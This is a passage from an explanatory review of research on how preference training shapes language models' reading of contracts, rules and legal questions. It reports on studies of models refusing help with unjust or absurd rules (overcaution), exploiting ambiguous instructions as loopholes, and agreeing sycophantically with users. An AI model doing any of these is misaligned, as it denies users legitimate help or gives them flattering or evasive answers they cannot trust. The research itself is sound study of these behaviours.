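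The larger models did respond to the disputes, but negating the question still made their verdicts inconsistent. Changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of claims that Llama-70B accepted by 44 percentage points in the base model and 46 in the tuned one. On the second wording, the tuned model's verdicts were overwhelmingly "not covered", although its probabilities were still weakly related to people's answers.

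A party to a dispute could exploit this by trying different wordings until one gives the desired answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this risk on Judge Newsom's two questions, about "landscaping" and "physically restrained". They searched for small edits that would push chatbots to the opposite conclusion, and found some subtle enough that a judge might make them by accident. The search shows that such wordings exist, but it doesn't estimate how often an honest user would run into one. The nine fixed wordings are more informative about that.

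Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, first posted in 2025, uses many more wordings and far fewer disputes. Choi took the five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation*, had Claude 3.5 rewrite each one 2,000 times, and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers varied across the versions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found considerable sensitivity to wording across different models, training methods and ways of extracting the answer. This agrees with the insurance study, in which base and tuned models were both unstable.

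Choi's rewordings sometimes changed the scenario or the disputed term, and a careful human reader might reasonably respond to some of those changes, whereas the insurance study kept the content as constant as possible. Choi's measure can also vary widely without affecting the outcome. If a model's probability in favor of the insured moves from 55% to 95%, the verdict is still that the insurer pays. For a court, the number of reversed verdicts matters more than the spread of the probabilities.

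*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025) treats Choi's experiment as the defining test of whether a system is fit to judge. The article promotes Arbitrus, a classifier that Kieffaber and his co-authors built, and reports that it gave the same answer to every rewording in a small version of the test. This is believable because a classifier sorts cases into fixed categories instead of generating text. But consistency alone doesn't make a system a good judge. On the plain yes-or-no question, tuned Llama-8B was perfectly consistent across 138 different disputes because it rejected every claim.

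### Which part of the training made the difference

Purushothama and colleagues attribute the changes to instruction tuning. They wanted to test Judge Newsom's argument about pretraining data, so they chose models that, apart from GPT-4, they describe as having had little or no training beyond pretraining.

However, the tuned models had also been through preference training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and Google's report on Gemma describes RLHF. The checkpoints that Yao and colleagues used show that the released chat version of OLMo 2 went through DPO as well. All six comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training. Either stage could have led Gemma-7b to accept 92 extra claims and Llama-8B to stop accepting 80.

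Even so, the mixed results are evidence against the simple hypothesis that people's preferences reliably teach models to give policyholders good news. If they did, the four Llama models should have moved in a similar direction, since one company trained them all with broadly similar methods. One accepted more claims, two accepted far fewer, and one did not change. Larger effects, such as a new bias toward the word "no", could still be masking a preference for good news. Separating these effects would require intermediate checkpoints, which are available for OLMo 2.

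The gain in fit to human judgments also has two possible explanations. Tuning may have improved how Llama-70B interprets clauses, or the base model may have already learned how people use "accessory" and tuning only taught it to express this when answering questions. Base models are poor at answering questions, so a low R² from a base model is weak evidence that pretraining taught it little about ordinary usage, but it is a reason not to query base models this way. The researchers reviewed by hand what base Llama-70B wrote after the first token and found that it agreed with the first token's verdict about 97% of the time. They did not check the tuned models, where earlier studies have found that first tokens and written answers disagree more often.

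In the Georgetown article, Waldon and colleagues dispute two claims as myths: that chatbots are "optimized to produce correct statements about ordinary language", and that their training text reflects the way people naturally use language. On the first, a rater choosing between two explanations of "landscaping" during preference training has no survey of speakers to consult. Purushothama and colleagues make a related point about asking a chatbot what a word means. The reply probably draws on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and forums, rather than summarizing how speakers use the word when nobody has asked them to define it. Pretraining supplies both kinds of text, and tuning a model to answer questions may encourage it to rely on writing about words.

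Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object on more political grounds that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable authorities on language. The insurance results partly support this objection, though they don't show intent. Two companies' tuning moved models of similar size in opposite directions, so that Llama-8B accepted no claims and Gemma-7b accepted 131. If an insurer had consulted one of these models and a policyholder the other, they would have received opposite advice on almost every dispute, and neither could have inspected the reasons.

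### Overstating agreement

The flat line for GPT-4 had a precedent. In 2023, Waldon and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with instruction tuning and RLHF, to predict how much people would agree about the insurance items in their survey, and it overestimated the agreement. Its predictions improved markedly when the prompt included some of the survey results, but they remained far from dependable.

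The people in the survey had made the same mistake. Those who accepted a claim by answering "yes" also expected about ten points more agreement with their answer than those who answered "no", other things being equal. So InstructGPT behaved somewhat like one person with an opinion, although its task was to estimate how many people would agree. A court that relied on its predictions could miss the ambiguity that *contra proferentem* requires.

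The InstructGPT result cannot show that tuning caused the overstatement, because there is no base version to compare. The wider probability ranges in all six of the later pairs make that explanation plausible. If tuning raises the probability a model gives one reading from 60% to 95%, its answers will be nearly unanimous when it is asked a hundred times, where a hundred people would have split.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar lack of variety in models' answers to 25 difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's, but they resembled one another more and seemed to favor governments and corporations. They differed systematically from people's answers on 19 of the questions, though only four of the differences were extreme. On one of those four, about the detention of an immigrant, a randomly chosen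 model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. A lean toward corporations is the opposite of what one would expect from models that had learned to side with consumers. But political attitudes can affect judgments about what is reasonable much more than decisions about whether a GPS unit is an accessory.

### Newer models and the case for trusting them

The insurance experiment included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) adapted the insurance items, collected new human judgments, and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in wording, but its answers still did not match people's well.

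In the terms of Grimmelmann and colleagues, reasoning narrowed the reliability gap but left much of the epistemic gap open. Users can notice that a model is unstable by asking it twice, but that check won't show them that a stable model departs from ordinary usage. The follow-up used fewer wordings than the original, so it may have missed some instability. Reasoning also doesn't always make answers stable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial reasoning models which party should win a case and sometimes got different answers to an identical prompt. Their task required judging a whole case, which involves many more steps than interpreting one term.

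Eric Martínez takes a more favorable view in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025). He asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and language models yes-or-no questions about disputes that American courts had decided on ordinary or plain meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Since the legal professionals also often disagreed with laypeople, Martínez concludes that models can match the lay consensus at least as often as the court does.

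Purushothama and colleagues accept that these figures are broadly compatible with theirs, including the 83% they obtained for GPT-4, but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that a judge should hesitate to rely on a model that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. They are right that there is no reliable sign, but their argument does not fully answer Martínez. If ordinary meaning is whatever laypeople would say, a judge's intuition is sometimes wrong too, and what matters is whether the judge or the model is wrong less often. GPT-4 also agreed with laypeople more often on items with a clear majority than overall, so it did worse on the divided items, where a judge would most want help. And because only one yes-or-no wording was used, we can't tell whether GPT-4 would have kept its answers under another.

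*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) also found that the pattern of models' judgments was close to that of laypeople. Laypeople tend to be formalists about contracts, holding the parties to the written terms, and the models did the same. The models got the direction of such effects right but often exaggerated or understated their size. Where lay intuition and legal doctrine conflict, they stayed closer to lay intuition. If models share people's formalism, tuning has at least not made them generally willing to excuse people from what they signed.

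All these studies treat public opinion as the standard. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that no experiment can establish whether a model's interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, try to get around this by hiding a negotiated term in a real contract and asking readers to predict it from the rest. Laypeople succeeded about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers recovered 59% of the terms, and language models 88%. The models consistently gave the same answer despite differences in training and prompts, in sharp contrast to Choi's results on five contract scenarios.

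The models used the contract's wording as well as their knowledge of standard terms. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to imply the opposite term, the models' predictions changed to match, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the contract's wording. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

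Predicting a missing clause differs from deciding what an unclear one covers, but the method would suit a comparison of training stages unusually well because the correct answer is the term the parties signed, whatever raters or survey respondents think of it. Researchers could give the same masked contracts to a base model and to each of its later checkpoints. If preference training had made the model more likely to predict terms that favor one kind of party, a growing share of its errors should favor that kind of party.

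## Does preference training make readings more charitable or more purposive?

When a user types "Can you make this email shorter?", a chatbot that answers "Yes" has read the question literally and missed the request. Raters mark such answers down, so preference training should teach a model to work out what people want from the words they happen to use. One might expect the same model to read a lease or a park bylaw in the same spirit. The argument has three premises:

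1. Raters prefer answers that grasp what a request was for.
2. Rewarding those answers teaches a model to look past the literal wording of requests.
3. A model that has learned to do this with requests will also do it with rules.

If all three are true, preference training should make a model's readings of rules more purposive. It might also make them more charitable toward the drafter, which is different from being more lenient toward the people the rule governs. It is unclear from this argument which of these a model would learn, because charitable and purposive readings of a request nearly always agree, since the same person chose the words and has the aim.

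Preference training might instead make models more formalist, because developers train chat models to be cautious, to answer consistently, and to obey instructions even when a user would prefer otherwise. A formalist applies a rule as written and sets aside sympathy, fairness and the rule's aims.

### What preference training teaches about requests

In easy cases, raters almost certainly reward responses that recognize what the user wanted, but they also reward literal compliance. Someone who asks for a 100-word summary without bullet points usually wants exactly that, and a model that writes 300 words because it thinks they would be more useful will lose the comparison. Preference training therefore teaches a model both to infer unstated aims and to respect stated limits. Rules consist largely of stated limits, so it isn't obvious which of these habits would carry over to interpreting them.

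There is more evidence on whether training teaches models to look past literal wording. If someone asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and you reply, "I wore gloves", you mean no, although you don't say so. Linguists call this unstated meaning an implicature. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) found that models instruction-tuned on varied example requests recovered implicatures significantly better than base models did. Base models have improved since then. When Yu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the test in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), the base version of OLMo-2-7B was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3 in the original study. Guessing would score about 50%, so pretraining alone now teaches a fair amount of this skill.

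Yu and colleagues also built a harder test from short conversations with two possible replies. In one, someone asks a coworker, "Are you going to the gym?" The coworker either admits to having slacked off lately or answers, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain what the speaker meant by each reply and why someone might choose it over the alternative. GPT-4.1 then compared explanations written by different checkpoints of the same model. For all six models, it rated the DPO checkpoint's explanations above the instruction-tuned checkpoint's, in 55% to 92% of comparisons. For five of the six, it rated the instruction-tuned checkpoint's explanations above the base model's.

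Yu and colleagues measured how well a model explains a meaning in writing, so their results support the argument less strongly than they seem to. GPT-4o drafted the reference explanations, so a DPO checkpoint could have won partly by writing more like another preference-trained model. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4.1's choices, though they might also have favored the more polished explanation. After DPO, more of the winning explanations won for their awareness of social roles and politeness, which would be little help in interpreting a statute.

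*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested which reading a model chooses, without asking for an explanation. In one task, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model decides whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Most listeners would say yes, but in strict logic "some" is compatible with "all". Other items tested whether "or" means "not both" and whether the model understood indirect answers like the one about gloves. The researchers gave every checkpoint the same four solved examples and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. The table shows the change from the instruction-tuned checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint.

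| Model family | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" | Indirect answers understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 46.2% → 14.1% | 5.1% → 2.0% | 76.5% → 73.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.3% → 37.2% | 31.3% → 19.2% | 73.3% → 70.5% |
| OLMo-3-Think | 39.7% → 53.8% | 50.5% → 48.5% | 76.8% → 75.1% |

DPO made Tülu 3 read "some" much more literally and OLMo 2 somewhat more literally, but it made OLMo 3 read it less literally. Scores on understanding indirect answers fell slightly in all three families, though the drops could be due to chance. Any gain in these models came in the training stage before DPO, which raised scores from 69.8% to 73.3% in OLMo 2 and from 67.0% to 76.8% in OLMo 3.

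Yu and colleagues tested two of the same families, Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and in both the DPO checkpoint won most comparisons against the instruction-tuned one. The most likely way to reconcile the two studies is that DPO made these models better at explaining what a speaker meant but no better at working it out. That weakens the argument from helpfulness, which depends on preference training changing the reading.

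Preference training can teach models to understand implied meaning when developers design it to do so. *Understand the Implication* (2025) trained models to reason about what an utterance implies, using both supervised examples and DPO, and reports better performance on such tasks. But general-purpose preference data covers whatever people asked, and most of its comparisons probably don't pair an answer that catches an implied meaning with one that misses it.

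Suppose a lease lets a tenant keep "a cat or a dog". An ordinary reader would probably take this to mean one animal, but on the literal reading of "or" the tenant may keep both. A model that became more literal would therefore favor the tenant here, and a study that recorded only which party won might mistake the change for leniency.

### Whether the habit carries over to rules

Someone who makes a request knows what they meant and will be annoyed if the model gets it wrong, whereas a statute's drafters may have disagreed about its aims and will never see the chatbot's answer. When a tenant asks whether her emailed notice counts under her landlord's clause, she is the person the model has learned to satisfy. To understand her request, the model has to recognize that she wants to know her legal position, but it doesn't have to read the clause purposively.

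People, including raters, also read rules differently from requests. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, reports a survey experiment at 15 sites around the world. It found a widespread tendency to put a rule's letter before its spirit when judging who had broken it, though the strength of this tendency varied a lot between sites. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral view of the act altogether.

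Raters usually work quickly, which might make them more purposive. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which some people had four seconds to judge whether someone had broken a rule, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The rule's text had a larger effect than its purpose in both groups, but the gap was smaller in the hurried group. On a scale where 1 would mean that a single factor decided every answer, the effects of text and purpose were 0.48 and 0.39 in the hurried group, and 0.66 and 0.24 in the group that had to wait.

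A rater comparing two answers about a "no dogs" sign may prefer the one that applies the sign as written, even if they would mark down an overly literal answer to a request to shorten an email. If so, preference training would teach a model to treat rules and requests differently. The size of the difference would depend on how many training examples involved rules, and developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish that information.

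Even with requests, models do not always look past the words. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models instructions that conflicted with what a user wanted, and had the user make an ambiguous request. The models sometimes chose a convenient misreading that let them keep to their instructions. A model that recognizes what a speaker means can still choose against a purposive reading when it has a competing goal.

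### The case for formalism

The formalism prediction also depends on a habit of obeying instructions carrying over to interpreting rules. Early evidence does not fit the prediction well. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) tested whether models kept to simple rules, and found that the official chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma did significantly worse than their base models. Both chat versions had gone through supervised and reinforcement learning on safety-focused data. Among larger models, the best tuned versions did better than their base models. All of these models are now old, and the benchmark measures obedience to rules whose meaning is clear, so a model could score well on it and still read an unclear rule purposively.

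Caution is easier to find in current models. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most, the user had little obligation to obey the rule because it was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority to make it, or should have had an exception for the user. One user, for example, is a journalist under an authoritarian government's censorship. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair and properly applied. Pattison and colleagues gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven model families and had GPT-5.4 classify the responses.

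The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about indefensible rules, either by refusing or by offering sympathy and alternatives that did not solve the problem. They failed 59.6% of the time even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. They helped least often, 22.7% of the time, when the rule was valid but the user had a good claim to an exception. These cases most resemble a purposive departure from a rule's text.

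However, refusing to help someone break a rule is different from reading the rule literally. The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the responses about indefensible rules, compared with 4.5% for the controls, but they often refused anyway. A model that refused may still have understood that the rule made no sense for this user. Pattison and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible, but they tested no base models. Behavior also varied widely between companies' models. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about indefensible rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the controls, so it was more permissive without being much better at telling bad rules from good ones.

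### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

The best-known evidence for formalism comes from *Judge AI* (2025), in which Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the case for an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges, and law students also took part in a version of it.

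The materials came in four versions. The defendant was portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not. A judge influenced by precedent should uphold the decision more often when it is consistent with precedent. If sympathy matters, the verdict should change with the portrayal of the defendant, even though the portrayal is irrelevant to the legal question.

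GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The students had behaved similarly, but the professional judges had responded to the defendant's character and felt less bound by precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make the model more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it to take sympathy into account. Neither worked. GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

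GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have advanced a lot since. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the pattern had held in further experiments. In one experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

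This evidence is a weak test of purposive reading. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's explanation that GPT is more formalist "in the sense of following precedent", and that judges are less formalist because sympathy sways them. A purposive judge might also follow precedent and ignore the defendant's character, since doing so doesn't require reading a rule by its words alone. The experiment is a better test of leniency toward the person the law governs, and GPT-4o was less lenient toward sympathetic defendants than the judges were.

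The cause of the formalism is also uncertain. Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law, because judicial opinions give formal reasons and leave out whatever else moved the judge. That would make pretraining responsible, but training for caution or raters who preferred answers that sounded lawyerly could have had the same effect. The similarity to law students fits either explanation, since students read the same opinions and also learn from people who grade their answers. A summary of Posner and Saran's 2025 study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, suggests that the tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, because prompting did not remove it. (Claude drafted the summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.) But a habit learned in preference training can also resist prompting. Running the appeal on GPT-4o's base model would help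 settle this, but OpenAI has not released it.

### When a rule's words and purpose conflict

Nunes and colleagues tested the conflict between text and purpose more directly. One of their rules is "No Dogs Permitted", which a restaurant owner posted to keep unruly pets from disturbing customers. Joe, who brings an unruly dog, violates both the text and the purpose. Steve, who has dinner with colleagues, violates neither. Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog and violates only the text. Bill brings a badly behaved pet monkey and violates only the purpose.

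Testing both Derek and Bill distinguishes a purposive reader from a lenient one. The purposive reader excuses Derek but says that Bill broke the rule, while the lenient reader excuses both. The formalist says that only Derek broke the rule. If the study had included only Derek, a model that excused everybody would have looked purposive.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) read stories about four rules, including a ban on vehicles in a park and a ban on shoes in an apartment. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each character broke the rule. Half the participants and half the runs of each model used published versions of the stories. The other half used new versions that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

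Both text and purpose affected every model's ratings. On the published stories, violating the text raised a model's rating by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and violating the purpose raised it by 1.7 to 2.6. On the new stories, the effect of text was smaller, at 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the effect of purpose was larger, at 2.4 to 3.2. People also gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, although the researchers had tried to match the two sets. The balance between text and purpose therefore depends partly on story details that the researchers missed, which is a reason to use many stories when comparing training stages.

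Nunes and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller, more recent models: Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The text had an effect of 1.8 to 2.7 points and the purpose 0.8 to 1.2 across the instructions and rating scales they tried. The models' average ratings usually tracked people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91.

So chat models consider a rule's purpose, but they generally give more weight to its words. This is evidence against a strong version of the argument from helpfulness, in which preference training makes models interpret rules mainly by their purpose. A weaker version could still be true, because the base models might have given the text even more weight. The results also don't establish that preference training produced the formalism, since the people in these experiments favored the text too, and a base model could have learned this from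 what people write.

Kou and colleagues' results provide another check on whether reading habits carry over from everyday sentences to rules. In 30 of 40 open reasoning models, they found that writing out reasoning before answering led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 read "some" as "not all" 20.6 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. If this literal habit spread easily to rules, more reasoning should also make models stick more closely to a rule's text. Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no detectable change in most of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the text instead fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. How a model reads "some" therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it reads rules, though the comparison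 is only suggestive because the two studies mostly used different models.

### Why chat models from different companies cannot fill the gap

No published experiment appears to have run cases like Derek's and Bill's on the same model before and after preference training. Finished chat models differ a lot, but comparing them is not a substitute for that test. In another experiment by Nunes and colleagues, which used yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus was clearly more formalist than Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a person had violated only the rule's text, Claude classified the rule as broken in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on whether the prompt mentioned a time limit or a delay, and Gemini did so in 54% to 70%. When the person had violated only the purpose, the figures were 18% to 24% for Claude and 46% to 49% for Gemini.

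Anthropic and Google also used different pretraining text, example answers and safety policies, any of which could have produced the gap, so we can't attribute it to Anthropic's preference training. Adding more companies wouldn't help much, because each has its own combination of differences. Comparing a company's successive models has the same weakness, since developers usually change several parts of the training at once.

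A more serious problem is that all of these chat models have had preference training, in unknown amounts, and we have no results from before it. Comparing them therefore can't show what the training changed. Purushothama and colleagues did have the base models in their insurance study. Tuning raised the number of accepted claims in some pairs of base and tuned models and lowered it in others, and nobody could have inferred those changes from the tuned models alone.

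*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested how five models applied 56 rules for AI behavior, and most leaned toward broad readings. This agreement between companies is no more informative, because the models could have learned to read rules broadly from preference training or from similar pretraining text. Broad readings also aren't always purposive. A purposive reading can broaden a rule, as when "dogs" is stretched to cover Bill's monkey, or narrow it, as when Derek's guide dog is exempted. The models also often disagreed, and for 20 of the 56 rules, at least one departed from the others in more than half of the scenarios.

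The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints from before and after DPO. Let D be a checkpoint's log-odds that Derek broke the rule, and M its log-odds that Bill, with the monkey, broke it. Half the difference, (M − D) ÷ 2, rises as the model becomes more purposive. The average, (M + D) ÷ 2, falls as the model becomes more lenient or just more inclined to answer "no".

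Suppose the instruction-tuned checkpoint has D = 1.0 and M = −1.0, which is a formalist pattern, and DPO lowers D, the value for Derek, to 0.2. If M rises to −0.4, half the difference rises from −1.0 to −0.3 and the average barely moves, so the model has become more purposive. If M falls to −1.8 instead, half the difference stays at −1.0 and the average falls from 0 to −0.8, so the model has become more lenient.

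Testing for charity would take another story, because a charitable reader might excuse Derek too, assuming that no sensible owner meant to keep out a guide dog. The researchers could use a customer with a sleeping puppy and add that the owner banned all dogs because she didn't want her staff arguing at the door about which ones were quiet. A reader who cares only about noise would let the puppy in because it disturbs nobody, while a charitable reader would keep it out, accepting that the owner had a good reason for the blunt wording.

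## Why might preference training favor the user?

A tenant who asks whether her emailed notice counts is hoping for a yes. If raters tend to prefer answers that give the user good news, preference training will make the model more likely to give it, whatever the lease requires. The model would then interpret the same lease differently if the landlord asked. This mechanism works in theory, but it is less certain that raters favor good news enough to produce the effect, and earlier stages of training can also make a model agreeable.

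### How raters' choices change a model's answers

In RLHF, the developer fits the reward model so that its scores, written r, predict which of two answers, A and B, raters will choose. The prediction usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

Probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. So if raters choose good news a little more often than its accuracy justifies, the reward model will score good news a little too high.

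The developer then trains the chat model to raise the average reward of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as:

New probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

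In this formula, x is the prompt, y is one possible answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for answering x with y. The old probability is the one the starting model gives to y. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β allows a large change. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r(x, y)/β). Z(x) is the sum of that product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

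DPO is designed to reach the same solution. Rearranging the formula shows that the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the change in the log-odds between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, uses this equation to fit raters' choices with the chat model's own probabilities.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the tenant is the user, and the starting model gives a probability of 0.40 to the reading that favors her, that the email counts. Raters' liking for good news adds 0.5 to the reward of any answer with that reading, and β is 0.5. Since exp(0.5 ÷ 0.5) is e, training raises the odds of the favorable reading by a factor of e, from 0.67 (0.40 ÷ 0.60) to 1.81. The new probability is 1.81 ÷ 2.81, or about 0.64.

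The result changes if raters don't care about good news, or if they also reward the correct reading.

| What raters reward | Reward lead of the favorable reading | New probability of the favorable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neither good news nor correctness | 0 | 0.40 |
| Good news (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Good news (0.5), and correctness (0.5) when the unfavorable reading is correct | 0 | 0.40 |
| Good news (0.5), and correctness (1.0) when the unfavorable reading is correct | −0.5 | 0.20 |
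| Good news (0.5), and correctness (0.5) when the favorable reading is correct | 1.0 | 0.83 |

With no bonus, exp(0) is 1, so nothing changes. An equally large reward for correctness cancels the bonus, and a larger one makes the model favor the user less than it did at the start.

The bonus of 0.5 shifts the log-odds by exactly 1. If raters reward good news for whoever is asking, the log-odds of the tenant's reading rise by 1 when the tenant asks and fall by 1 when the landlord asks, so the party effect grows by 1 with no overall shift. If raters sympathize with tenants instead, the log-odds rise by 1 in both cases, which is an overall shift with no party effect. Preference data in which almost every user is a tenant would fit both explanations equally well, so the reward model could learn either.

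*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formulas to show that training barely changes a model that is already confident. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a larger change.) If the tenant's reading had started at 0.02 instead of 0.40, the same bonus would have raised it only to about 0.05. The bonus should therefore mainly affect clauses whose meaning the model is unsure of.

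Raters can prefer the agreeable answer in most comparisons without giving it a higher average reward, because the average depends on the log-odds of their choices. Suppose they pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and 1% of the time in a tenth, where that answer is dangerously wrong. If all ten kinds are equally common, the average log-odds are slightly below zero, so light training would make the model slightly less agreeable. The effect of strong training is harder to predict because a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

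These results assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Real training has neither, so the formulas predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### Do raters reward agreement?

The idea that preference training favors the user comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its cause in the data used for preference training. According to Shapira and colleagues, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. People and reward models also often chose a well-written sycophantic answer.

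In an earlier study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts in which a simulated user describes themselves and their views, then asks for the model's opinion on a related question. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The two studies are compatible, since raters could reward agreement without being its original source.

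A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), measured the raters' preference and found it modest. The paper examined three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, who each picked the best of four answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched those of the majority of human graders in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

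The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
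| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. When the answers differed in agreeableness, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.36. If the invented example used this lead in place of 0.5, training would raise the tenant's reading from 0.40 to 0.58. Community Alignment's smaller lead would raise it to only 0.45. These estimates are rough because β is invented and the more agreeable answers may have had other merits.

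The contested claims are the closest match to an unclear clause, since there are arguments on both sides. Raters favored agreement on these claims in all three datasets, by up to 19.6 points. Invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena had the largest gap in the table, but they resemble a quarrel with a friend more than a question about a lease.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the questions produces more sycophantic models, which could make datasets differ. A rater who wrote the question may share the user's mistaken belief and so prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas an independent rater is less likely to. Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but its overall gap is smaller than that of HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. The conjecture remains untested because the datasets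 also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them. It matters for legal questions because a tenant rating answers about her own deposit has a stake that a paid rater lacks.

Developers also use language models as raters, and the instructions for these raters can accidentally reward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on a rubric that emphasized it and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained to emphasize the values and 36.9% in those trained to emphasize the opposites. The researchers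 had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause problems. When they tested 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a kindly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that rubrics usually do.

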